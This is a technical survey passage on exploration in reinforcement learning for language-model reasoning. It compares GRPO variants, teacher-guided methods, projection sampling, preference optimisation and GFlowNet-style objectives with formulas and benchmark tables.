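GRPO ignores groups in which every answer is wrong, so it doesn't directly reinforce those failures. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) suggests that the damage comes from updates on easier problems. These updates change parameters that all problems share, and they can make the model's outputs less varied before it samples a rare correct solution often enough to reinforce it.

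The theory predicts that losses should concentrate on problems the base model rarely solves, which Zhou defines as those it solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. On Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level benchmark, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about the size of the variation between the three training seeds. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, however, pass@256 on the rarely solved ones fell by 39 points. Zhou used one batch of base-model answers to classify the problems and another to measure the loss, which avoids the bias of selecting problems the base model had solved by luck.

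The size of this loss is uncertain because Zhou's counts are inconsistent. One table gives an average of 201 lost problems across the whole set, and another gives 654 among the rarely solved problems alone. But the direction agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results and with a single run that Zhou stopped after 300 updates. That run had the same pass@1 as the full run of 1,000 updates, 25.0%, but a higher pass@256, 70.2% compared with 68.4%.

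Zhou's method first samples the base model eight times on each prompt. If none of the answers is correct, training replaces the GRPO update with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. Yuan and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, concentrating training on the prompts where Zhou withholds the GRPO update. Both methods may work because they counteract the drift that easier problems cause. GRPO and Zhou's method both found almost no correct answers to problems outside the base model's practical reach, so the improvement came from keeping solutions the base model could already find.

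Rare solutions can also disappear on prompts that the model often solves. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group is mixed, and so changes the model, without containing any example of a rare correct approach. If the model is right with probability $\mu$ and uses the rare approach with probability $\tau$, the chance for a group of $N$ is

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

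For example, suppose half of the answers are correct and one in twenty is correct and uses the rare approach. The chance that a group produces an update without including the rare approach is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare approach. Groups of eight, the riskiest of the three, are a common choice. Consistent with this, GRPO had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 on AIME 2025 with groups of eight than with groups of two.

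Plyusov and colleagues multiply each advantage by $(1-X/N)^\gamma$, where $X$ is the number of correct answers in a group of $N$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This weakens updates on prompts the model already solves often. With groups of eight, the weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% under GRPO, and by 3.2 and 3.6 points under two GRPO variants, DAPO and CISPO. These gains are over ordinary training, so they don't establish that the trained model beats the base model.

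### A curriculum with some outside help

Cai and colleagues claim to go beyond the base model. Each round of their curriculum has three steps:

1. The current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, with three random seeds, to establish how hard it finds each one.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and the model does SFT on them.
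3. GRPO trains the model on a range of difficulties chosen to include both hard problems and some that the model can already solve.

After three rounds, the trained models' pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', across five models and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500). The base models had left a total of 538 problems unsolved, summed over the five models, and the trained models solved 226 of these. With ordinary GRPO, average pass@256 ended 0.5 points below the base models'.

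This is weak evidence about exploration because the solutions used for SFT came from a teacher. Even a few dozen solutions can teach a model an approach that it would rarely try, and Cai and colleagues don't report how well the models would have done with SFT alone, without GRPO. The result still suggests that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of outside help.

Some of the base scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5% with one attempt in DeepSeek's own tests. Perhaps the evaluation cut off long answers or failed to extract the results. If so, some of the apparently new solutions may reflect shorter or better-formatted answers. The counts of unsolved problems are doubtful too. For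 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper reports 86.

### Searching on purpose

*Coverage* also limits deliberate exploration, according to the theory in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). Poor coverage need not increase the number of answers that a learner must have scored, but it does increase the computation needed to find good ones. Suppose the reward depends linearly on a few features of an answer. Scoring a few well-chosen answers could then reveal what a good answer looks like. But if the learner can obtain answers only by sampling from the model, and good ones have a probability of one in a million, it will still need about a million samples to get one.

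Coverage of single steps can be far better than coverage of whole answers. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right half the time. Sampling whole solutions would take about a thousand attempts to get one right, but a learner that could recognise and keep each correct step before sampling the next would need only about two samples per step. A verifier that checks only the final result doesn't identify which steps are correct.

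Exploration bonuses are meant to make better use of each sample by rewarding unfamiliar answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies this idea to final answers, which are usually few enough to count for a mathematics problem. It uses the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that gives larger bonuses to options the learner has tried less often. Suppose seven of eight answers to a prompt are 12, one is 35, and all are wrong. GRPO alone learns nothing from this group, but a bonus for rarity would favour 35. However, 35 may be no closer to the correct answer, and the paper stresses that bonuses on right and wrong answers need careful handling.

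With that handling, the method improved test scores at every $k$ the researchers measured. They also found that when training makes answers to some problems less varied, answers to other problems become less varied too, which supports Zhou's explanation of why rare solutions vanish. A second version of the bonus, which compares answers within the current batch instead of over the whole training history, gave a better balance between accuracy and variety at test time. The experiments covered only single-turn problems with checkable answers.

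Counting final answers can't distinguish two different arguments that reach the same number. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty from the model's internal representations. Their approach builds on elliptic bonuses from earlier reinforcement learning, which in a common form are

$$b(y)=\sqrt{\phi(y)^\top\Big(I+\sum_i\phi(y_i)\phi(y_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi(y)},$$

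where $\phi(y)$ is a list of numbers representing the answer and the $y_i$ are earlier answers. If ten earlier answers all have the representation $(1,0)$, another one like them gets a bonus of 0.30, while an answer at $(0,1)$ gets 1. Some other novelty measures require training an extra network, which is awkward with large language models. Tuyls and colleagues report benefits when a model searches for varied answers at test time, and they extend the method to training. The bonus can pick out an unusual answer only after the model has written it, so the search still begins with what the current policy is able to sample.

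## Demonstrations and hints for problems the model cannot solve

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO has no gradient, and a novelty bonus can only favor some wrong answers over others. The usual remedy is to supply a solution written by a person or a stronger model. Methods differ in how they make that solution learnable for the weaker model. If they succeed, they show that the model can learn from a solution that someone else found, but not that it can find one itself.

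SFT on the outside solution, the obvious approach, often works badly. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an early version of a paper discussed below, warns that written solutions are expensive and make poor training targets. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) found that SFT on the dataset's solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems from 31.5% to 24.3%. Several newer methods therefore train the model on less of the outside text, or none.

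### Teacher traces inside the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which treats a whole outside solution as one more sample. Each GRPO group holds seven answers from the current model and one correct solution that DeepSeek-R1 wrote earlier. The trainer computes advantages over all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the model's seven answers all fail, R1's solution gets an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the advantage of R1's solution drops to 0.125, so the model imitates R1 mainly on problems it fails to solve by itself.

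Yan and colleagues set R1's probability for every token to 1 in the importance ratio, so they don't have to compute the actual probabilities or deal with the mismatch between the two models' tokenizers. The ratio $w$ then equals the model's own probability for the token, so training mostly reinforces the parts of R1's solution that the model would have written anyway, and entropy falls quickly. To counter this, LUFFY replaces $w$ with $w/(w+0.1)$. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the logit of R1's token, before multiplying by the advantage.

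| Model's probability for R1's token | SFT | Unchanged weight | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

When the model gives a token a probability of 1%, LUFFY's gradient on that token is about eight times as large as it would be with the unchanged weight. At a probability of 0.1%, however, the gradient is still only a hundredth of what it would be under SFT.

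Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and compared several ways of using the same R1 solutions. The scores are averages (%) over six mathematics benchmarks and three broader ones.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
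| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher than reinforcement learning on the same problems. The paper's headline gain of 6.4 points is over models that other groups trained on other data. LUFFY beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning by only 1.9 points in mathematics, but by 13 points on other subjects, and it used 59% as much GPU time. The most relevant test here used Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems. The model's training reward fell to zero when it learned only from its own answers, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

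*OGER* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds solutions from two more teachers and a bonus for correct answers that differ from the teachers' solutions. The bonus applies only to the model's own correct answers, so if all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, the bonus is zero and the model again depends on the teachers' solutions.

### Hints and partial solutions in the prompt

A trainer can also put the outside text in the prompt and train only on what the model writes after it. STaR did this in 2022 by showing the model the correct answer after a failure. Guide, a method from Nath and colleagues, reveals less. When all attempts at a problem fail, the model tries again with a hint that describes a general approach. GPT-4o wrote these hints from human solutions, with instructions not to reveal the steps.

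The model must eventually succeed without the hint, so Guide weights each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If the hint raises the probability of a decisive step from 2% to 60%, that step gets a weight of about 0.03, so the steps that depend most on the hint count the least. Like LUFFY, which has the same problem with unlikely tokens, Guide reshapes its weights.

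Nath and colleagues prove that, for one small update, Guide's extra expected improvement on a problem is proportional to

$$(1-p)^k\,\tilde A\,p,$$

where $p$ is the success rate without a hint, $k$ is the number of attempts and $\tilde A$ is the average advantage of the hinted answers. With eight attempts and a fixed $\tilde A$, the rest of the expression peaks at 0.043 when $p$ is about 11%. It falls to 0.001 when the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and to zero when the model never succeeds. The theorem therefore promises the most help on problems that are hard but not hopeless.

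The measured gains were modest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 82.7% of MATH500 with Guide and 80.8% with a version of GRPO that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. With 16 attempts, it solved 93.6% and 92.6%. The largest average gain over ordinary GRPO across mathematics benchmarks was about 4%.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) targets harder problems by giving the model the opening of a correct solution. The model continues from there and earns the usual reward for the final answer, but never trains on the opening. Unlike Guide, POPE treats the guided answers as ordinary samples. It relies on skills learned with the opening carrying over to the same problem without it.

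Practice with hints could help a model solve a problem without them. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. With the first five steps in the prompt, the model succeeds once in 32 attempts, and 22% of groups contain a success. If practice with this hint raises its success rate on each of the last five steps to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem without the hint about once in 98 attempts, even though it has not improved on the first five steps. About 8% of groups without the hint will then contain a success.

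According to a reader's notes on *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed each test problem 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The notes call these problems "provably unsolvable" for the model, which is too strong, because 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. Two standard exploration bonuses failed on these problems. Qu and colleagues report that POPE enlarged the set of problems the model could solve and substantially improved its results on difficult benchmarks. The early version of the paper adds that mixing in easy problems can hurt, because the updates may then go toward sharpening answers the model already gives.

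Solved examples of other problems can also help. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) adds two of them to half the prompts at the start of training, then steadily lowers that share to zero by the end. The paper tests this on Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in most language models' training data. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining included Q code solved none of the test problems without examples in its prompt and 0.4% with them. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved 5.0% of the problems. With examples during training, it solved 26.3%.

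With GRPO, the model received partial credit for each unit test it passed, but it seems to have learned mostly syntax from this signal. The examples improved GRPO on each of five puzzle tasks, by 1.3 to 22.3 points, but they lowered accuracy on two of the five with a different policy-gradient algorithm.

### A teacher with the answer in its prompt

On-policy distillation gives a signal even when every answer is wrong, but it needs a better model as the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) create that teacher by putting an expert demonstration in the prompt of a copy of the student. This copy scores the answers that the student writes from the problem alone. The student therefore trains only on text it wrote without help, and the demonstration affects only the scores.

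Karan and colleagues ran this method on chemistry questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It raised accuracy from 34.3% to 61.8%, as did SFT on the expert solutions. On five older benchmarks, the model averaged 59.7% before training, 56.8% after self-distillation and 52.0% after SFT. In mathematics, however, self-distillation lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 31.5% to 26.7%.

A likely reason for the failure is that the 3-billion-parameter model had no instruction tuning and made poor use of the demonstration. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) represents how well a model uses the demonstration as a context strength between 0 and 1 in a small mathematical model. At 1, the demonstration alone makes the untrained model behave as desired, while at 0 the teacher starts with no advantage over the student, so the student has nothing to learn from it.

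### Rewriting expert solutions towards the model's own style

Karan and colleagues change the SFT data but not the loss. With their method, projection sampling, they turn each expert solution into one the base model would be more likely to write, while trying to preserve its content.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model writes the text $x$ for a given problem, and let $C$ be the set of acceptable solutions. In mathematics these are solutions that use the expert's information and reach the right answer. Among all distributions $\pi$ that produce only acceptable solutions, Karan and colleagues want the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. Write $Z=\sum_{x\in C}p(x)$ for the base model's chance of writing an acceptable solution, and $p_C(x)=p(x)/Z$ for its own distribution restricted to $C$. Every $x$ that $\pi$ can produce then satisfies $p(x)=Z\,p_C(x)$, so

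$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_{x\in C}\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{Z\,p_C(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_C)-\log Z.$$

The term $-\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the other term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=p_C$. The best training data are therefore the base model's own acceptable solutions in their original proportions. This is the same distribution as in *RL's Razor*, and RFT samples from it directly.

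RFT needs many samples when $Z$ is small. The first success comes on draw $n$ with probability $(1-Z)^{n-1}Z$, so it takes $1/Z$ draws on average. That is four draws for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, and a million for one it solves once in a million attempts. The distance between the closest correct data and what the model would write, $-\log Z$, also grows, from 1.4 for the easier problem to 13.8 for the harder one.

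Metropolis-Hastings sampling avoids the wait for a first success by starting from the expert's solution. One step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current solution and keep only the text before it.
2. Show the base model the problem, the expert's solution and the kept text, and have it continue in its own words.
3. Replace the current solution $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability
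$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{p(x')\,\kappa(x\mid x')}{p(x)\,\kappa(x'\mid x)}\Big),$$
where $\kappa(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$, and $p$ is the model's probability without the expert's solution in the prompt.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so there is no need to know $Z$. Suppose there are two acceptable solutions, A and B, and in a million attempts the base model writes A four times and B once. RFT would need about 200,000 draws to get one of them. If the rewriting step proposes A from B as often as B from A, the sampler accepts every move from B to A and a quarter of the moves from A to B. It settles at 80% A and 20% B, the same four-to-one odds as in the base model, because moves in the two directions then balance (0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 × 1).

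Karan and colleagues also prove that no step increases the KL divergence between the data and the base model. To make the sampling practical, they build each solution in blocks and run ten rewriting steps after adding each block. By their formula, a solution of $T$ tokens in blocks of $B$ with $N$ steps per block requires generating about $NT^2/(4B)$ tokens. With $N=10$ and $B=32$, that is about 270,000 tokens for the maximum length of 1,856, as many as in 145 complete attempts. At that length, rejection sampling would use fewer tokens for any problem the model solves more often than about once in 145 attempts. For a solution of 300 tokens, the threshold is about once in 23 attempts. The method does this sampling only once, before training.

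Computing the acceptance probability takes an extra pass through the model, so Karan and colleagues simplified the algorithm in their experiments and kept a new version whenever the base model assigned it a higher probability than the current one. In the example with A and B, this rule would always end at A. It moves towards more likely text instead of sampling from $p_C$, so the proofs don't cover it. The measured KL divergence still fell as the number of steps rose from 0 to 10, and accuracy after SFT tended to rise. Between 94% and 96% of the rewritten solutions were correct.

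The next table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on older abilities (%). The expert solutions came from GPT-5 in chemistry and from existing datasets in the other two subjects. UFT is a variant of GRPO that shows the model expert solutions while it samples.

| Training | Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B |
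|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 / 59.7 | 32.8 / 60.1 | 35.3 / 59.7 | 31.5 / 42.2 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 / 52.0 | 56.7 / 59.0 | 44.8 / 35.3 | 24.3 / 38.9 |
| SFT after one plain rewrite | 61.3 / 55.8 | 56.3 / 60.4 | 45.7 / 51.2 | – |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 59.7 / 60.0 | 46.6 / 50.1 | 26.7 / 40.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | – | 45.7 / 41.4 |
| UFT | – | – | – | 47.0 / 42.1 |
| SFT after projection sampling | 66.0 / 58.6 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 45.8 / 51.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 |
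| Projection sampling and SFT, then GRPO | – | – | – | 54.5 / 43.0 |

Projection sampling beat SFT trained on the original solutions in every column, with a 25-point lead in mathematics. This is good evidence that much of SFT's poor reputation comes from the training data. Projection sampling also preserved older abilities at least as well as self-distillation in every case. On the new tasks, the two methods are closer than the paper's title might suggest, because self-distillation scored higher in medicine and on chemistry with Olmo.

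Projection sampling's lead over reinforcement learning is also less certain than it looks. On the hard mathematics problems it is 3.8 points over GRPO and 2.5 over UFT, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points on each score. Karan and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of passes for SFT but ran GRPO and UFT with default settings. They also report a lead of 26.9 points over GRPO on MATH500, which is hard to believe because GRPO scored only 31.3% on MATH500, which includes easy problems, but 45.7% on the test that leaves them out. Something in the evaluation, perhaps the extraction of answers, probably lowered the baselines' scores. Without MATH500, projection sampling's average lead over GRPO in mathematics shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.3.

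The comparison omits RFT, although RFT has the same target distribution. The untrained models already solved about a third of the test problems, so plain rejection sampling would probably have found correct solutions for a good part of the training set. An experiment limited to problems with no successes in, say, 128 attempts would show more clearly what the rewriting adds.

The rewritten data seem to suit only the model that rewrote them. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on solutions that Olmo had rewritten, it reached 57.3% accuracy in chemistry, below the 61.8% it reached with the unmodified expert solutions. They also report that Olmo could solve more chemistry problems than before at every number of attempts. On one problem, its success rate rose from zero to 67.2%. They describe this as learning fundamentally new capabilities, which are new for Olmo, but it learned from solutions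 that GPT-5 had written.

### Choosing solutions the model finds unlikely

By contrast, *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) selects correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability. Its method, OXA, chooses 50,000 solutions with high perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, from about 2 million correct R1 solutions. The full method also lowers the probability of wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability, using the loss $-\log(1-p)$ on each token with a very small weight.

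Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on equal numbers of solutions chosen in different ways, and each resulting model was then trained with reinforcement learning. The scores are average single-attempt accuracies (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

| R1 solutions used for SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely under the model | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Random | 20.2 | 22.7 |
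| Unlikely | 26.2 | 28.4 |
| Unlikely, with confident errors suppressed | 25.6 | 29.0 |

The choice of solutions made a six-point difference, and 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning did not close the gap. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage over random solutions was about three points both before and after reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues also preferred long solutions, but choosing long ones that already had a high probability under the model helped only slightly.

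Projection sampling changes the wording of a given solution, while OXA changes which solutions the model sees. This difference may explain why the most likely solutions didn't win here, even though Karan and colleagues argue that data close to the model are best. A solution can have high perplexity because its phrasing or its idea is unfamiliar, and a model may learn most from a new idea in familiar words. OXA's selection also avoids extremes. Mu and colleagues tested perplexity ranges between 2 and 3.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 29% to 50%. Nobody has yet combined the two methods by selecting unlikely solutions and then rewriting them.

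### How much reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations

If good demonstrations exist, reinforcement learning may add little to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) tested this on synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses failed training runs from logs and settings. A program grades each part of the diagnosis and gives partial credit. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one pass of SFT over 1,200 demonstrations raised the average score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of GRPO from the same starting model raised it to 0.314.

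They then preregistered a longer comparison. Two passes of SFT reached 0.828, and 60 further steps of GRPO reached 0.830, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. On tasks with unfamiliar wording, GRPO added 0.33 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Sixty steps of GRPO without demonstrations reached only 0.325 on the hard tasks.

The study is very small. It used one model and one training seed, and all its computation cost $8.69. Sixty steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, produce 7,680 answers. DeepSeek used about 700 times as many to train R1-Zero. The demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the tasks, which favours SFT about as much as an experiment can.

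Other studies found larger gains from reinforcement learning after demonstrations. It added 4.1 points to SFT in Yan and colleagues' mathematics runs and 5.0 points after projection sampling. Sagtani and Garg suggest that their own gain was so small because the model seemed to repeat the same mistake on each attempt, which gives GRPO no difference between answers to learn from. After SFT, the model still made mistakes on 160 of the 200 hard tasks, and on 95 of those its three test answers all received the same score. They expect reinforcement learning to add more when a model's remaining mistakes vary between attempts, but they have not tested this.

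## Objectives other than reinforcement learning that search for themselves

The methods in the last section train a model on solutions that a person or a stronger model found. Without those solutions, the model has to search for new ones itself, and several objectives outside ordinary policy-gradient training are meant to improve that search.

Arguably, changing the loss can do little for exploration, because a loss determines how much each answer in a batch counts but can't add an answer to the batch. If every sampled answer is wrong, no loss, including GRPO and DPO, can supply the right one. On this view, exploration depends on which model generates the answers, how many it generates, and how randomly it samples them. The loss would matter only indirectly, by changing the model that generates the next batch.

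### Optimism in preference training

Online DPO usually draws both answers in a pair from the current model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail even with fresh samples and correct labels. Their example has only two possible answers, and the starting model almost never gives the better one. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, online DPO can stay well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

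Their method, XPO, changes both the sampling and the loss. In each round the current model writes one answer to a prompt and the starting model writes another, $\tilde y$. A preference model labels the pair, and the next policy minimises

$$\sum_{\text{all pairs so far}}L_{\text{DPO}}\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

The second term lowers the probability of answers that the starting model already gives, so other answers become more likely and the next round tries some of them. Reinforcement learning theorists call this optimism because the learner treats options it knows little about as promising until it has tried them. If an option turns out to be bad, the new labels correct the mistake.

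XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible fixed distribution would cover all the policies under consideration, not on whether the starting model covers good answers. With two answers, a coin flip gives each one half the time, so the coverage constant is at most 2 and the exponential wait disappears. For long answers, the constant can still be enormous. The proof also assumes that the trainer finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is not convex.

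The experimental results were much less striking. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and iterative DPO scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, another test of chat answers, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift such scores by 3 to 4 points, so both differences could be due to chance. An existing model trained with iterative DPO on four times as many generated answers scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Neither test measures whether XPO found answers that the starting model would practically never give.

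XPO is a partial exception to the argument about losses because its extra term drives exploration. But it works by changing what the model samples next, and it needs new answers and new labels in every round.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, come from research on problems such as designing molecules, where a chemist wants many good candidates and not just the best one. They learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. For language models, the usual choice is to multiply the reference model's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which leads to the trajectory balance loss:

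$$L_{\text{TB}}=\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

This loss is zero for every answer only if the model is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, the same policy that DPO targets. Cao and colleagues used the same identity to derive their consistent update for old data. The advantage of trajectory balance is that it can train on answers from any source that gives every answer a nonzero probability.

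The target also preserves variety, because when every correct answer earns the same reward, it keeps correct answers in the reference model's proportions. If the reference model uses one approach a ninth as often as another, the target keeps that ratio, whereas plain reward maximisation may drop the rarer approach altogether. But the loss can't raise the probability of a correct answer that has never been sampled.

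*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) uses this freedom to separate searching from training. Several slightly outdated copies of the model write answers into a shared store, while a trainer draws from the store and updates the current model. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 54.6%, averaged over three runs. Each run took 82 minutes on four GPUs, and training was nearly 50 times as fast as with the only competing method of similar accuracy.

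The method can learn from old answers, but for 95% of the questions in these runs, the trainer took answers from the newest batch, which were at most three updates old. Refreshing the copies more often improved accuracy. In a summarisation test, using the newest batch for 40% of prompts instead of 50% lowered the win rate from 82% to 67%. The largest model trained this way had 2.8 billion parameters.

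In a more revealing test, the model wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers from another model. The loss stayed the same, but the number of GPUs rose from 4 to 64, with nearly all of them used for searching. This raised the share of successful prompts from 94.5% to 97.6% and made the prompts more varied, which agrees with the view that exploration depends on data collection. A slower, synchronous version with a single searcher still produced the most varied prompts, so adding searchers recovered only part of the variety lost by running asynchronously.

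*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to a model with 32 billion parameters. FlowRL samples eight answers per prompt, as GRPO often does, and a small extra network estimates $Z$. Because the loss covers whole answers, long ones produced exploding gradients, so FlowRL divides log-probabilities by answer length. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 16 answers per problem for Qwen2.5-32B. The last column covers six benchmarks, including two not shown.

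| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 23.1 | 76.9 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 38.3 |
| PPO | 26.9 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 28.8 | 43.3 |
| FlowRL | 24.0 | 73.8 | 80.8 | 38.2 | 48.4 |

FlowRL's ten-point lead over GRPO is weak evidence in its favor because the GRPO baseline was poorly trained. That baseline scored lower on Minerva than the base model did, and DeepSeek's much longer reinforcement learning run on the same base model reached 91.6% on MATH, 30 points higher than this GRPO run. With the 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL led GRPO by only 3.2 points on average and trailed it by 10 points on AMC 2023.

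FlowRL also spreads its answers less evenly than "in proportion to reward" suggests. Before training, it normalises the rewards in each group and multiplies them by 15. If four of eight answers are correct, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1, and the target multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. Dividing by length makes the preference even stronger. In practice, the target almost excludes wrong answers, much as GRPO's does.

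Some evidence suggests that FlowRL produces more varied solutions than PPO. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated FlowRL's solutions to AIME problems nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, pass@16 was 49.5% before training, 54.5% after PPO and 56.3% after FlowRL. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones, so results at 16 attempts can't show whether FlowRL extends what the base model can solve. FlowRL also depends on correcting for answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model. Without this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

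### More weight on rare successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how much each prompt counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success probability $p$, whereas its method, MaxRL, aims at the average of $\log p$, the usual objective in supervised learning. The two gradients are

$$\nabla p\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p,$$

so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a multiplier of 100 under maximum likelihood and one that it solves half the time gets 2.

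The trainer doesn't know $p$, but the gradient of $\log p$ equals the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers. MaxRL therefore samples $N$ answers from the current model and divides the summed gradient of the correct ones by the number of correct answers, where the plain policy gradient divides by $N$. With a finite group, the expected multiplier is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p},$$

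which can never exceed $N$. For groups of eight it is 7.7 at $p=0.01$ and 2.0 at $p=0.5$. The harder problem then gets 3.9 times the multiplier of the easier one, compared with 1.4 times under GRPO and 50 times under exact maximum likelihood. More samples usually just make a gradient less noisy, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

MaxRL is a borderline case between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Its basic update is SFT on correct answers from the current model, and every prompt with at least one correct answer counts equally. This is close to iterated RFT with new samples at every step. The practical version subtracts a baseline, so it also learns from wrong answers in groups that contain a correct one. The paper reports up to 20 times GRPO's efficiency when a perfect verifier chooses among several answers at test time, which suggests that the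 extra weight on hard problems helps preserve rare solutions. MaxRL learns more from rare successes, but if all $N$ answers are wrong, the update is zero, so it doesn't make the first success any easier to find.

### Search before fine-tuning

SFT can be part of exploration if something other than plain sampling supplies the answers. Expert iteration began that way in board games, where a tree search found better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then learned to imitate them. In language models, search has mostly meant sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones, which has been done with models as large as Google's PaLM 2. These loops start from what the model can already write, and in Havrilla and colleagues' runs they added few problems to the set the model could solve.

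A real search also needs a way to tell which partial answers are promising, and a verifier that checks only the final result can't provide one. Projection sampling gets this guidance from an expert's solution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduces power sampling, which uses only the model's own probabilities, without training, a reward or a verifier. It draws whole answers in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's distribution and $\alpha$ is typically 4.

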